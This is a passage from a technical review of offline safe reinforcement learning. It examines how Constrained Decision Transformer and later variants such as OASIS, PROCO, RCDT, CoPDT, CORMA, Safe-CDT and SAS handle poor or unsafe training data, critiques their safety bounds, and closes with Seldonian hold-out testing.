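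CDT did by far the worst on Drone-Run, where its cost was 7.56, or about 151 violations in an episode of 200 steps. That average exceeds the violations in any single recording in the full DSRL dataset for this task, where the maximum is 140, so CDT was not simply copying reckless behaviour. Its average cost on the other five tasks was 1.4.

Yao and colleagues attribute CDT's failures to its need for plenty of high-quality data, since recordings with both high reward and low cost are rare in these datasets. This fits the theory of target conditioning, which gives only a weak guarantee for a pair of targets that few recordings reach. However, they report only one limit and one set of targets in this comparison, so asking for less reward might have produced a safer policy.

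FISOR stayed within the limit on five tasks with the same data. It is designed to avoid all violations, which makes a limit of 20 easier to meet. Its average reward was lower than CDT's. Its results show that the tempting datasets still contained enough information to learn a fairly safe policy on most tasks.

Yao and colleagues report that most existing methods also failed to learn a safe policy from the other kinds of data. A mismatch alone would not explain the failures on conservative data, because copying overcautious drivers should lower reward rather than safety.

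In a similar test in the DSRL paper, Liu and colleagues made tempting datasets by discarding the higher-reward recordings from the lower half of the cost range, and "low-reward" datasets by discarding those from the upper half. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, the tempting data usually led to policies with high reward and high cost, while the low-reward data tended to reduce cost. The low-reward result resembles the one for the reduced datasets above, since both deletions remove the recordings that make unsafe behaviour seem rewarding.

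### Generating the missing data

Giving more weight to the good recordings doesn't work if there are hardly any, so OASIS generates new ones. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the diffusion model on short stretches of recorded states, giving it the reward and cost of each stretch as inputs.
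2. Take a starting state from the dataset and generate a new stretch from it, with a cost target based on the limit and a reward target chosen to suit the data.
3. Work out the action between each pair of successive states with a second network, and label the steps with learned models of reward and cost.
4. Train an ordinary offline method, here BCQ-Lagrangian, on the generated steps.

In step 2, the program estimates the noise twice, once with the targets ($\hat n_y$) and once without them ($\hat n_\varnothing$), and combines the estimates as $\hat n_\varnothing+w(\hat n_y-\hat n_\varnothing)$. A weight $w$ above 1 increases the targets' influence.

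The experiment separates the effect of the data from that of the learner unusually well, because it trains BCQ-Lagrangian on three datasets. The average cost was 3.2 with the original data, 1.8 with data from a simpler generator and 0.5 with data from the diffusion model. The simpler generator produced almost the same data whatever targets it received. In the task where a car drives in a circle, the diffusion model produced positions inside the safety boundary when the cost target was low, and positions closer to the circle when the reward target was high.

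Safety still came with lower reward on some tasks. On Drone-Run, OASIS earned a reward of only 0.13, while CDT earned 0.84 with 151 violations. Yao and colleagues call OASIS robust to the number of denoising steps. All their policies stayed within the limit, but the cost on one task varied widely, at 0.16, 0.79 and 0.00 for 10, 20 and 40 steps.

Yao and colleagues support the method with two bounds. The first limits the difference in cost between a learned policy and the best safe policy to at most $2C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two distances, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step. One distance is between the states in the data and the states the best safe policy visits, and the other is between the two policies' actions. Since this is only an upper limit, a mismatch could cause violations but won't necessarily do so.

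The second bound applies to a policy trained on the generated data:

$$J_c(\pi)-\kappa\le\frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_{\text{gen}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{inv}}}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon_{\text{reg}}}{2}}\right).$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ is the diffusion model's error, $\epsilon_{\text{inv}}$ is the error in working out the actions, and $\epsilon_{\text{reg}}$ is the KL divergence between the learned policy and the generated behaviour. With $\gamma=0.99$ and costs of at most 1 per step, the factor in front of the brackets is 200. The bound therefore guarantees at most one excess violation in the discounted total only if the terms in brackets add up to no more than 0.005. Even with a perfect generator, $\epsilon_{\text{reg}}$ would have to be below 0.00005.

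The assumption behind $\epsilon_{\text{gen}}$ is a more serious restriction. It requires that some pair of targets makes the model generate nearly the same states that the best safe policy would visit, with the error measured in exactly those states. A tempting dataset has few such states. If no driver ever braked for a bend, the model might still generate a plausible stretch of braking, but the theorem gives no reason to trust it. The cost labels on that stretch would also be extrapolations.

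### Falsely safe recordings

Some recordings look safe when the behaviour in them isn't. For the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues simulated this on Drone-Run by changing the total cost of between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost recordings to a value below the limit. High-cost recordings tend to have high rewards, so CDT's relabelling is likely to pick the altered ones as examples. They tested CDT's two countermeasures separately.

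| Share of high-cost recordings falsified | Cost when sampling near the frontier | Cost with the density filter |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 1.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 2.0% | 0.86 | 1.32 |

With clean data, CDT's cost on this task was 0.58. Neither countermeasure changed average reward much. Nine of the ten policies in the table are safe, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the countermeasures can reduce the effect of outliers.

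The protections may well help, but the test has no version of CDT without them. An unprotected CDT might have reached a cost of 5, or it might have done just as well. The cost also doesn't rise steadily with the share of false recordings. With 1% false recordings, sampling near the frontier gave a cost of 0.31, about half the cost with clean data, and false labels are unlikely to have made the policy safer. Differences between training runs are probably as large as most of the effects in the table.

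The one failure is also odd. CDT's cost was 1.32 with the density filter and 2% outliers, even though the filter removes the false recordings in the illustration with the same share of them. The normal recordings it also deleted there had low reward and high cost, and removing them may have contributed to the failure. The cause could equally have been a bad set of training runs.

Liu and colleagues suggest two further remedies that they did not test. One is to estimate the probability of every recorded transition, multiply these probabilities along each trajectory and discard the least probable trajectories. This would remove very unlucky laps as well as very lucky ones. If a driving style causes a crash once in a thousand laps, deleting the improbable laps could remove the only evidence of the crash.

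The other remedy is to count how often relabelling uses each recording and discard any with a very large share. The paper's example is a recording that supplies 80 out of 100 relabelled copies. But the best genuine recording can easily have a share that large. In the earlier example with three recordings, whose rewards and costs were (60, 5), (80, 9) and (100, 30), relabelling draws cost targets between 5 and 30. It uses the (80, 9) recording for every target from 9 up to 30, which is 84% of the range, so the rule would discard the recording that CDT most needs to learn from.

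The noise filter in DSRL is harsher. It falsifies the costs in up to 10% of the high-cost recordings and raises their rewards. Liu and colleagues found that several methods did much worse, and they single out CPQ, which lost a lot of reward and incurred more cost on the SafetyGymnasium tasks. CPQ ignores any action whose estimated cost is above the limit, so a few false labels can make it accept an action that is slightly over. If an action really leads to 11 violations and a tenth of its recordings show none, the average is 9.9, and CPQ accepts the action under a limit of 10. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion about CDT from this test.

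Both tests falsify recordings after the fact by attaching the wrong number to reckless driving, so they don't reproduce real luck. A lucky recording accurately shows what happened, and such recordings may be too common for an outlier filter to remove, as in the earlier gamble.

### Smaller datasets

DSRL also has a filter that thins the data. Averaged over the tasks in each simulator, the cost of most methods fell with more recordings. BCQ-Lagrangian and CPQ depended noticeably on the amount of data, while CDT still performed well with sparse data. Liu and colleagues suggest that CDT might suit settings where recordings are hard to collect.

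This is encouraging for CDT, but thinning is a mild defect if the remaining recordings still cover the whole range of reward and cost. Relabelling uses only the best safe recordings, so CDT might lose little from having fewer of the others. A small company with 200 recordings from two similar drivers, however, has data that are both scarce and narrow, and the filter gives little evidence about how CDT handles narrow data.

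The content of a dataset can matter much more than its size. On a task in which a ball rolls in a circle, Yao and colleagues obtained a good policy from generated data less than 2% the size of the original tempting dataset.

### Too few examples of danger

At the other extreme, Xue and colleagues removed all unsafe data from the DSRL datasets for 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks. In twelve of the tasks a robot navigates around obstacles, and in the other five a robot must not exceed a speed limit. They set the cost limit to zero for the methods that accept one, and counted a policy as safe if it averaged at most ten violations. A cost of 1 in the next table therefore means ten violations.

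| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Safe tasks out of 17 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloning | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.43 | 8.66 | 1 |
| CPQ | 0.39 | 17.58 | 1 |
| COptiDICE | 0.26 | 3.37 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |

After training on data that contained no violations, CDT averaged about 78 violations per episode. FISOR averaged 107, although it had performed very well with tempting data. FISOR can't learn which states are still safe if every state in the data has the same label.

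CDT has a similar weakness, which follows from its design. If every recorded cost is zero, the cost-to-go is 0 at every step of every recording, so the network can learn nothing from it. Relabelling doesn't help, because it draws cost targets between the lowest and highest recorded totals, which are both 0. CDT is then effectively a Decision Transformer with one useless input. In use, its first violation takes the cost-to-go below zero, to a value that never appeared in training.

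The reward target still influences the policy and may draw it towards the riskiest of the remaining recordings. CDT had more violations than plain cloning on 12 of the 17 tasks, fewer on four, all of them speed-limit tasks, and the same number on one. On the navigation tasks, CDT averaged about 101 violations and cloning about 42.

The cloning result is puzzling. The DSRL figures for the same twelve navigation tasks imply that a clone of *all* the data commits about 36 violations per episode, so removing the unsafe data seems not to have helped. On the speed-limit tasks it helped a great deal, with about 51 violations instead of 218. The paper does not specify whether the researchers removed whole trajectories or only the steps with a violation. Removing single steps would explain the navigation results, since the data would still show robots driving up to an obstacle but no longer backing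 out of it. If they removed only steps, the test is harsher than training on safe trips, and CDT might do better with safe trips.

PROCO, the method that Xue and colleagues propose, tries to supply the missing danger from outside the data:

1. A person describes the safety rule in words, and a large language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The instructions ask for a rule slightly stricter than the real one.
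2. The researchers check the program on 100 unsafe samples kept back for this purpose, all of which it should label as unsafe. It should also flag between 10% and 30% of the safe data. If it fails either check, the language model revises it.
3. A set of networks learns from the data how actions change the state. Starting from recorded states, these networks predict where other actions would lead, and the program labels the results.
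4. An existing offline method uses the imagined violations to estimate which states are still safe.

In one task, the real rule forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program flagged 2% of the safe data and the second flagged 40%. The third used a distance of 0.45 metres for hazards and 0.6 metres for pillars.

Adding PROCO to FISOR reduced the average from 107 violations to 6. Average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14, and was 0.1 or less on 7 of the 15 safe tasks, so much of that safety came from doing very little. The predictions are also reliable only for very few steps. Predicting one step ahead gave the cost of 0.60, but predicting five steps ahead raised it to 4.41. The increase came mainly from the navigation tasks, where the networks predict the robot's movements less accurately.

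Xue and colleagues prove that, for every recorded state, adding PROCO either doesn't lower the estimate of danger or leaves it high enough for the state to count as infeasible. They conclude that the method can't make a policy less safe by underestimating danger, however inaccurate its predictions. But the theorem only covers the estimate, so a policy can still become less safe in practice. When they added PROCO to other methods, the cost for a two-legged walking robot rose from 0.00 to 2.08 with LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 with CAPS.

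Restoring the unsafe data improves FISOR only gradually. With a tenth of it restored, FISOR still averaged about 69 violations, and three different random selections gave nearly the same result. PROCO stayed at about 7. With all the unsafe data restored, PROCO was safer than FISOR but earned less reward. Xue and colleagues did not repeat this test with CDT or combine CDT with PROCO, so it isn't clear how many unsafe examples CDT needs before its cost target starts to work.

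### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that pessimistic offline methods often learned good and safe policies on standard benchmarks even when every reward in the data was zero or had the wrong sign. A method that only maximised reward should have failed completely. This result seems to support the idea that data without violations is ideal for training a cautious method.

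Li and colleagues' explanation is that pessimism gives the learner a long-term incentive to stay within the data, whatever the reward, which they call a survival instinct. Suppose a hopping robot's episode ends when it falls, and most of the recordings show it hopping for a long time. Falling leads to a situation with no further data, which a pessimistic learner treats as bad, so the learner keeps the robot upright even if the reward is meaningless. They prove that this incentive can lead to a nearly optimal and safe policy if the data are biased in the right way.

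How much protection pessimism gives depends on the data. A policy that stays among the recorded states and actions will mostly keep to the speed limit if all the recorded drivers did, but it will speed if they all sped. A trust region around reckless drivers keeps the cost high for the same reason.

The methods in Xue and colleagues' experiment may have done so badly with safe data partly because of how a program treats the end of a recording. Suppose a car reaches a junction. In the recordings, cars that turn left finish the lap and earn a further reward of 10. Cars that turn right earn 15 within a few seconds, and then an operator stops them just short of a barrier. Neither route contains a violation. If the program treats the stop as the point where the data run out and assigns a penalty of 100 to whatever comes next, the right-hand route is worth $-85$ and the car turns left. If it treats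 the stop as an ordinary end of the episode, the right-hand route is worth 15 and the car turns right.

CDT would turn right in this example if the user asked for a high reward. It labels the two routes with returns of 15 and 10, both with a cost of 0, and has no penalty for reaching a state where the recordings stop. Imitation keeps each action close to the recorded ones, but doesn't account for whether the data covers the states that follow.

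Pessimism must also be strong enough to keep the policy within the area the data covers. In a case study by Xue and colleagues, a four-legged robot was rewarded for following a circle that extended beyond the safe region. Although FISOR trained only on safe data, its policy left the area the data covered and crossed the safety boundary. The survival instinct is therefore a plausible explanation for some surprisingly safe results, but users cannot rely on it without testing.

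### CDT against its own data

These experiments also give evidence on whether CDT is at least as safe as the behaviour it learned from. On the tempting data of Yao and colleagues, CDT had a lower cost than a clone of the same data on five of the six tasks. On the data without violations, it had a higher cost than the clone on most tasks. This is probably because the cost target is useful only when the recorded costs vary, while the reward target pushes the policy towards riskier behaviour in both cases. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it directly, because no one varied the two targets separately on the damaged data.

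The Drone-Run results allow a comparison of CDT with the recordings themselves instead of with a clone. If the tempting dataset for that task came entirely from DSRL, as most of the data did, no recording in it had more than 140 violations, so their average was at most 140. CDT averaged 151. One such case is enough to rule out a general guarantee that CDT will be at least as safe as the behaviour it imitates.

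The evidence that CDT tolerates falsified and sparse data is much weaker. It consists of a single task without a control and a set of averages over simulators. A more informative experiment would remove the safe recordings from a dataset in stages while keeping its total size fixed, and train CDT at each stage with and without relabelling. Running each policy with several cost targets would then show at what point, if any, lowering the target stops reducing the cost.

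## Revised Constrained Decision Transformers

Researchers have revised several parts of CDT, including its training labels, its loss and the inputs it receives in use. Most of the evidence for these revisions comes from broad benchmark datasets, with very little from data containing few safe recordings.

### New labels for the training data

Wang and Zhou designed CQDT to combine the good parts of different trajectories, which CDT rarely does. It builds on *Q-Learning Decision Transformer*, which has no cost limit and uses dynamic programming to learn how much reward is attainable from each state. That method replaces the recorded returns-to-go with these values and trains a Decision Transformer on the new labels. CQDT also relabels CDT's trajectories with learned values, but weighs reward against safety when doing so.

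In the earlier example of two half-clean laps, CDT labels the clean first half with a cost-to-go of 15. A value function can learn from the other lap that a clean second half is possible, which would lower the label to 0. A request for zero cost would then match the data from the start of the lap.

The new reward and cost labels have to come from the same continuation. Suppose the fastest way to finish from halfway earns a reward of 50 with 15 violations, and the safest earns 30 with none. No way of driving the second half would match a label of 50 reward and 0 cost.

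Relabelling also adds the value function's errors to the training data. If the function underestimates the cost of the second half of a lap, the transformer learns to imitate a dangerous first half when the user asks for a safe lap. Such underestimates are more likely when the data contain few safe continuations. Wang and Zhou report that CQDT outperformed several baselines on a variety of benchmarks, but those results do not establish how well it performs when safe continuations are scarce.

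*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* relabels the data without estimating future cost. Its method, B2R, discards trajectories that exceed the cost limit and shifts the cost labels of the rest to a single fixed budget. With a limit of 10, laps with costs of 5 and 9 would both start with a cost-to-go of 10, and a lap with a cost of 30 would be discarded. The cost label then marks a boundary instead of a value to match. This should improve coverage, because all the safe laps share one cost target. But if no recorded lap is within the limit, B2R has no data to learn from.

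### RCDT: a cost penalty in the loss

Bai and colleagues criticise CDT for matching the cost target when it should be keeping cost low. Their own method, RCDT (February 2026), keeps both targets as inputs but changes the loss to

$$-\sum_{\tau}\sum_t W_\tau\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t)\;-\;\eta\,\mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)] .$$

The first term is CDT's imitation loss with a weight $W_\tau$ on each trajectory. The second favours actions with a high estimated future reward, and the third penalises actions with a high estimated future cost. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also combines a conditional transformer with estimates of future reward and cost.

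Training works as follows:

1. The program gives each trajectory the weight $W_\tau=e^{aR(\tau)}/(1+e^{-b(c_0-C(\tau))})$, where $c_0$ is a reference cost and $a$ and $b$ are settings. With $a=0.01$, $b=0.1$ and $c_0=10$, a lap with reward 80 and cost 9 has a weight of 1.17, and one with reward 100 and cost 30 has a weight of 0.32.
2. It trains the policy on short stretches of the recordings. Two critics, for reward and cost, start learning after the first 50,000 of 200,000 training steps.
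3. It raises $\lambda$ when the average estimated cost is above a reference level and lowers it otherwise. Bai and colleagues set this level to 10 in all their experiments.

The program adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ using an imprecise measure of safety. It averages the cost critic's estimates over steps throughout the recordings, not only at the start. If violations occur at a steady rate, the average future cost is half the episode's total, so an average of 10 could correspond to 20 violations per episode (ignoring discounting). The program also uses the same $\lambda$ whatever cost target the user later chooses. Bai and colleagues accept this and describe the reference level as a guide for training instead of a hard constraint.

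RCDT also brings back the estimate of future cost that CDT avoided. If that estimate is too low, the penalty can disappear while the reward term keeps pushing the policy towards riskier actions. An ablation suggests that losing the penalty matters, because without it the method had a higher cost than CDT on all three tasks tested (0.82 versus 0.30, 0.54 versus 0.22 and 0.08 versus 0.03).

Bai and colleagues retrained CDT with its original code and compared it with RCDT on 34 DSRL tasks, using the usual three limits per task and five training runs.

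| Simulator | CDT reward | CDT cost | CDT tasks within limit | RCDT reward | RCDT cost | RCDT tasks within limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SafetyGymnasium (17 tasks) | 0.55 | 1.09 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 13 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 7 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 7 |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.40 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 9 |

Of the 34 tasks, RCDT met the limit on 29 and CDT on 23, but RCDT's cost was higher than CDT's on 17, usually because it used more of the allowed cost to earn reward. On nine of the 29 tasks, RCDT's average cost was between 0.95 and 0.99, close enough to the limit that the average could include violations of the strictest of the three limits. The comparison leaves out DSRL's four Button tasks, and CDT exceeded the limit on all four in the original benchmark.

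Bai and colleagues also tested both methods on worse data for the five speed-limit tasks. In one test, they deleted the 20%, 30% or 40% of trajectories with the highest returns. In the other, they kept only the trajectories with the highest and lowest returns. RCDT met the limit in all 30 settings and CDT in 28. CDT exceeded it on the simulated cheetah task, with a cost of 1.64, and on the hopping robot task, with a cost of 1.50.

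These tests remove recordings based on their return, not their cost. Deleting high-return recordings can even make a task easier, as it did in Liu and colleagues' test with reduced datasets. The speed-limit tasks are also among CDT's easiest, with costs of 0.30 or less on the full data. RCDT therefore seems to tolerate the loss of high-return recordings, but how well it tolerates the loss of safe ones is still unknown.

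### CoPDT: predicting a suitable reward target

CDT's user has to choose a reward target compatible with the cost limit. Xue, Zhang and colleagues present CoPDT in *Adaptable Safe Policy Learning from Multi-task Data with Constraint Prioritized Decision Transformer* (2025). CoPDT sets the reward target automatically and can also handle several tasks with different definitions of cost.

CoPDT identifies the task from an expert's example trajectory. One network encodes the steps with no violation and another encodes the steps with a violation, and the average of the results describes the task to the transformer. If one task has a speed limit of 1 and another has a limit of 2, a step at a speed of 1.5 is a violation only in the first task. A different network therefore encodes that step in each task, so the two descriptions differ. Earlier methods used only a few steps as an example, and these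 often contained no violation.

This design could fail if the expert is very careful. A trajectory driven entirely at a speed of 0.9 violates neither limit, so the split does not distinguish the two tasks.

In use, CoPDT replaces the reward target at every step:

1. A network trained on the recordings predicts a normal distribution of returns-to-go for the present state and remaining cost allowance.
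2. The program draws a set of values from this distribution.
3. It picks the value at quantile $\beta$ as the reward target. With $\beta=0.8$, for instance, 80% of the values are lower.
4. It passes this target and the remaining cost allowance to the transformer, which chooses the action.

Suppose that laps with six violations left at halfway went on to earn 45 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The target would be about 49 at $\beta=0.8$ and about 57 at $\beta=0.99$.

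$\beta$ is meant to start high and fall as the car uses up its allowance. The published formula takes the smaller of this falling value and the final value $\beta_{\text{end}}$, which would keep $\beta$ at $\beta_{\text{end}}$ until the allowance runs out. It should presumably take the larger. Xue and colleagues usually adjust only $\beta_{\text{end}}$, and advise lowering it if the policy is unsafe. This avoids retraining, but someone has to observe the violations first.

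A high quantile can also set a reward target that was reached only by luck. In the earlier gamble example, one in eleven of the recordings with no cost is a lucky gamble with a reward of 10, and the rest are safe actions with a reward of 4. With the exact distribution, CoPDT's rule gives a target of 4 at $\beta=0.8$, which leads to the safe action. At $\beta=0.99$ it gives a target of 10, which leads to the gamble and an expected cost of 18.

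The experiments covered 26 tasks from OSRL, the software library released with DSRL. Those that varied the limit used values of 10, 20, 40 and 80. Xue and colleagues report that CoPDT met the constraints on more than twice as many tasks as earlier methods based on the Decision Transformer. In the tests with several constraints, CoPDT used an expert trajectory to identify each task, which a user with poor data may not have.

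### CORMA: several constraints at once

A car may have one budget for speeding and another for crossing boundaries. CDT could take a cost-to-go for each, but every added constraint would lengthen its input. With a context of ten steps, the input has 40 tokens for one constraint and 80 for five. Doubling the tokens quadruples the number of comparisons, because a transformer compares every token with the others.

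*CORMA* (October 2026) replaces the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. Mamba keeps a running summary of the sequence and updates it with each new token, so doubling the number of tokens only about doubles the computation. The update depends on the token, so the network can keep useful information and drop the rest. CORMA took 37% less time to choose an action than the transformer-based methods.

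Like CoPDT, CORMA predicts a suitable reward target from the remaining allowance. It trains in three stages:

1. A Mamba network learns to imitate the recorded actions, given the state, the return-to-go and all the costs-to-go. The program then freezes it.
2. A separate small network for each constraint, called an expert, learns which returns-to-go went with that constraint's remaining budget. The program freezes these too.
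3. A router learns how much weight to give each expert, based on the state and the share of each budget that remains.

The program multiplies the experts' distributions together, raising each to the power of its weight, and draws the reward target from the result. Suppose the speeding expert's distribution has a mean return-to-go of 60 and the boundary expert's has a mean of 40, both with a standard deviation of 5. With equal weights, the average target is 50, which is two standard deviations too high for the boundary budget. If the router gives the boundary expert 90% of the weight, the average falls to 42. The formula doesn't ensure that the strictest constraint determines the target, so safety depends on the router having learned to recognise that constraint.

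The experiments tested combinations of budgets that were absent from training and scored each policy by its worst constraint, a stricter measure than the average. CDT severely violated constraints. Replacing its transformer with Mamba improved the results, but the policy still failed when several budgets changed at once, so changing the architecture was not enough. CORMA generalised better than the other methods. These experiments tested how it handles unfamiliar budgets, not how it performs with unsafe or narrow recordings.

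### Safe-CDT: adjusting the targets in use

*Safe-CDT*, listed on the ICML 2026 website, is for adapting a trained CDT to an environment with different dynamics or a different budget. It adjusts the reward and cost targets according to how achievable they appear, applies cost-aware reweighting, and makes small changes to the network with LoRA, which trains a few added weights instead of the whole network.

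Safe-CDT's theory includes probabilistic safety bounds for a finite number of episodes, a critical budget, and a sufficient condition for safety to carry over from one environment to another. The method judges whether a target is achievable with the Wilson score, a standard way of estimating a probability from a count. If $k$ of $n$ episodes exceed the budget and $\hat p=k/n$, the upper end of the Wilson interval is

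$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for a 95% interval. After 20 episodes without a failure, the upper end is still 16%. Getting it down to 5% takes 73 such episodes.

The interval assumes that episodes are independent and that the policy and environment stay the same. It is approximate, so its real coverage can differ from 95%. If the program changes its targets or weights after each batch of episodes, the earlier counts come from a different policy. Counts from live episodes measure how often CDT reaches a target, but every failure among them is a real violation. Old recordings avoid new violations, but they only show how often the recorded drivers reached the target, which can differ from CDT's rate.

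An interval based on live episodes remains usable when the training data contain little safe behaviour, because it depends only on what the policy does. In that case it would show a high failure rate, and adjusting the targets can help only if some target leads to safe behaviour.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tested this condition by running CDT with several cost targets on 15 DSRL tasks with budgets of 20 or 25. The targets worked well on the five speed-limit tasks and the two Circle tasks. On the eight Goal and Button tasks, CDT exceeded the budget at every target. On one task where a car drives to a goal, lowering the cost target reduced the average only from 40.9 violations to 37.8. On one Button task, the cost stayed near 100 at every target.

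*Certified Safety Curation* attributes this to recordings missing from the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the data for these tasks contain low-cost recordings. BC-Safe, which clones only those recordings, had normalised costs of 0.28 and 0.52 on the same two tasks in the DSRL benchmark, though it earned much less reward than CDT. The data probably lack recordings that combine low cost with high reward, so lowering the reward target too might have worked better.

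Safe-CDT's main test also used car-and-goal tasks, moving from the easier version to the harder one. Its average cost was 8.56 against a budget of 30, and it had the lowest violation rate of the methods compared. A sweep of 150 runs also supported using the cost target as a control. Since targets alone failed on Goal tasks in the other sweep, the reweighting or the fine-tuning may explain much of this success. Safe-CDT's safety varied across other pairs of environments. The test changed the environment but kept the safe recordings in the training data.

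### SAS: prompts from imagined episodes

In *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, Han, Kim and Lee (2026) try to make a trained model safer without changing its weights or choosing new targets. Their method, SAS, gives the model a short example of behaviour to follow, much like an example in a language model's prompt. It works with either a Decision Transformer or CDT.

The model first needs an extra component that predicts the next state, so that it can imagine episodes. SAS scores each imagined step by its energy, $E(s,a)=-\log\hat\rho(s,a)$, where $\hat\rho$ estimates how often the model visits that state and action. Unfamiliar steps have high energy. Before an episode, the program does the following:

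1. It imagines $N$ trajectories from the starting state and finds the highest energy in each.
2. It chooses the trajectory whose peak is lowest and takes the few steps leading up to that peak as a provisional prompt.
3. It imagines $M$ more trajectories with this prompt. For each, it counts the steps that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, meaning that a function based on energy does not increase from one step to the next. (Control theorists use such functions to prove that a system stays within a region.)
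4. It chooses the trajectory with the highest count, takes the final prompt from it in the same way, and starts the real episode.

By default, $N$ and $M$ are both 5 and the prompt is five steps long. None of these steps uses the cost.

Han and colleagues give a bound on the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves a region of familiar behaviour:

$$P(\text{leaves the region})\le\left(\frac{\bar E}{c_2}\right)^{NT}+\exp\left(-\frac{2Mk^2(c_2-c_1)^2}{TL^2}\right).$$

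Here $\bar E$ is the average energy in the dataset, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the limits of the region's energy, $T$ is the trajectory length, and $k$ is a scaling constant. The theorem assumes the Lyapunov function changes by at most $L$ per step. The proof also treats the steps as independent draws from the dataset, although Han and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent steps under standard conditions.

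A more serious problem is that the proof's first term is the probability that *every* step of every imagined trajectory lies outside the region, but a trajectory leaves the region if even one step does. Suppose 1% of steps lie outside, and the program generates five imagined trajectories of 200 steps each. The probability that all 1,000 steps lie outside is practically zero, but the probability that each trajectory contains at least one such step is $(1-0.99^{200})^5$, or about 49%. Han and colleagues interpret the bound as improving with longer trajectories, although longer trajectories have more chances to leave the region.

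The second term relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms is likely to exceed its average. The proof applies the inequality to the number of failed Lyapunov checks without subtracting the average number, so this term can also be too small.

Even a corrected bound would concern familiarity, not cost. The paper's argument that familiar behaviour is safe depends on the policy already spending little time on costly steps. Suppose 95% of the recorded drivers enter a bend too fast and 5% brake. If the model reproduces these proportions, speeding has an energy of about 0.05 and braking an energy of about 3, so SAS favours an example of speeding. When safe behaviour is rare, the method therefore steers the policy away from it. Han and colleagues acknowledge that SAS works without cost information because DSRL's demonstrations are concentrated in safe regions.

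In the paper's own tests on four Circle tasks and eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, a policy cloned from all the data usually exceeded twice the cost limit. A Decision Transformer with SAS exceeded the limit on all twelve tasks. CDT with SAS met it on all twelve, compared with six for CDT alone, perhaps because more careful behaviour is closer to what a model with a cost target already does. On the BulletSafetyGym tasks, average reward fell by half, from 0.68 to 0.34.

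On twelve Goal, Push and Button tasks, SAS reduced the Decision Transformer's average cost from 1.24 to 1.03. A randomly chosen imagined prompt reduced it to 1.13, more than half of the improvement. The share of episodes with at least one violation fell only from 89% to 87%. Imagining 100 trajectories instead of five made no significant difference overall and raised the cost on one task, although the bound shrinks very quickly as $N$ grows.

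### Scores on the same tasks

Most of these methods have no test in common. Safe-CDT's main result is about transfer between environments, CORMA's tests vary several budgets at once, and CoPDT learns from many tasks. RCDT and SAS were both tested on the same twelve SafetyGymnasium tasks, with the same DSRL data and limits. The next table shows their average results over those tasks.

| Method | Source | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
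|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CDT | Han and colleagues | 0.49 | 1.15 | 4 |
| CDT with SAS | Han and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.69 | 11 |
| CDT | Bai and colleagues | 0.45 | 1.48 | 4 |
| RCDT | Bai and colleagues | 0.49 | 1.24 | 8 |

CDT with SAS was safer than RCDT and earned slightly less reward. But the two papers' results for CDT itself differ by 0.34 in average cost, more than RCDT's improvement of 0.24 over its own baseline. On one task where a robot pushes a box, CDT's cost was 0.65 in one paper and 1.69 in the other. Han and colleagues' figures for CDT appear to be the published DSRL ones, so some of SAS's advantage may come from differences in training rather than from the prompts.

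## Statistical tests and shields for a learned policy

The methods described so far try to make a policy safe through training. A user can also check the finished policy, however it was trained, and reject it if the evidence of safety is too weak.

### Testing on data kept back

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) sets out this approach for machine learning in general. It calls an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if the algorithm returns an unacceptable result with probability at most $\delta$. For a cost threshold, the condition is

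$$\Pr\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)]\le\kappa\big)\ge1-\delta ,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that the algorithm returns. As in the finite-sample bounds, $\delta$ is the probability of drawing a misleading dataset. A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy that should earn a high reward and also pass the test in step 3.
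3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's cost that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the threshold, and otherwise returns "no solution found".

Suppose the test data are $n$ episodes driven by the candidate itself, each with a cost between 0 and 100, and their average cost is 7. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution within that range, gives the upper bound

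$$7+100\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At 95% confidence with 1,000 episodes, the bound is about 10.9, so the candidate fails against a threshold of 10. With 2,000 episodes and the same average, the bound is about 9.7 and the candidate passes. At that average, the candidate needs at least 1,665 episodes to pass. Even a policy with no violations in any test episode needs at least 150.

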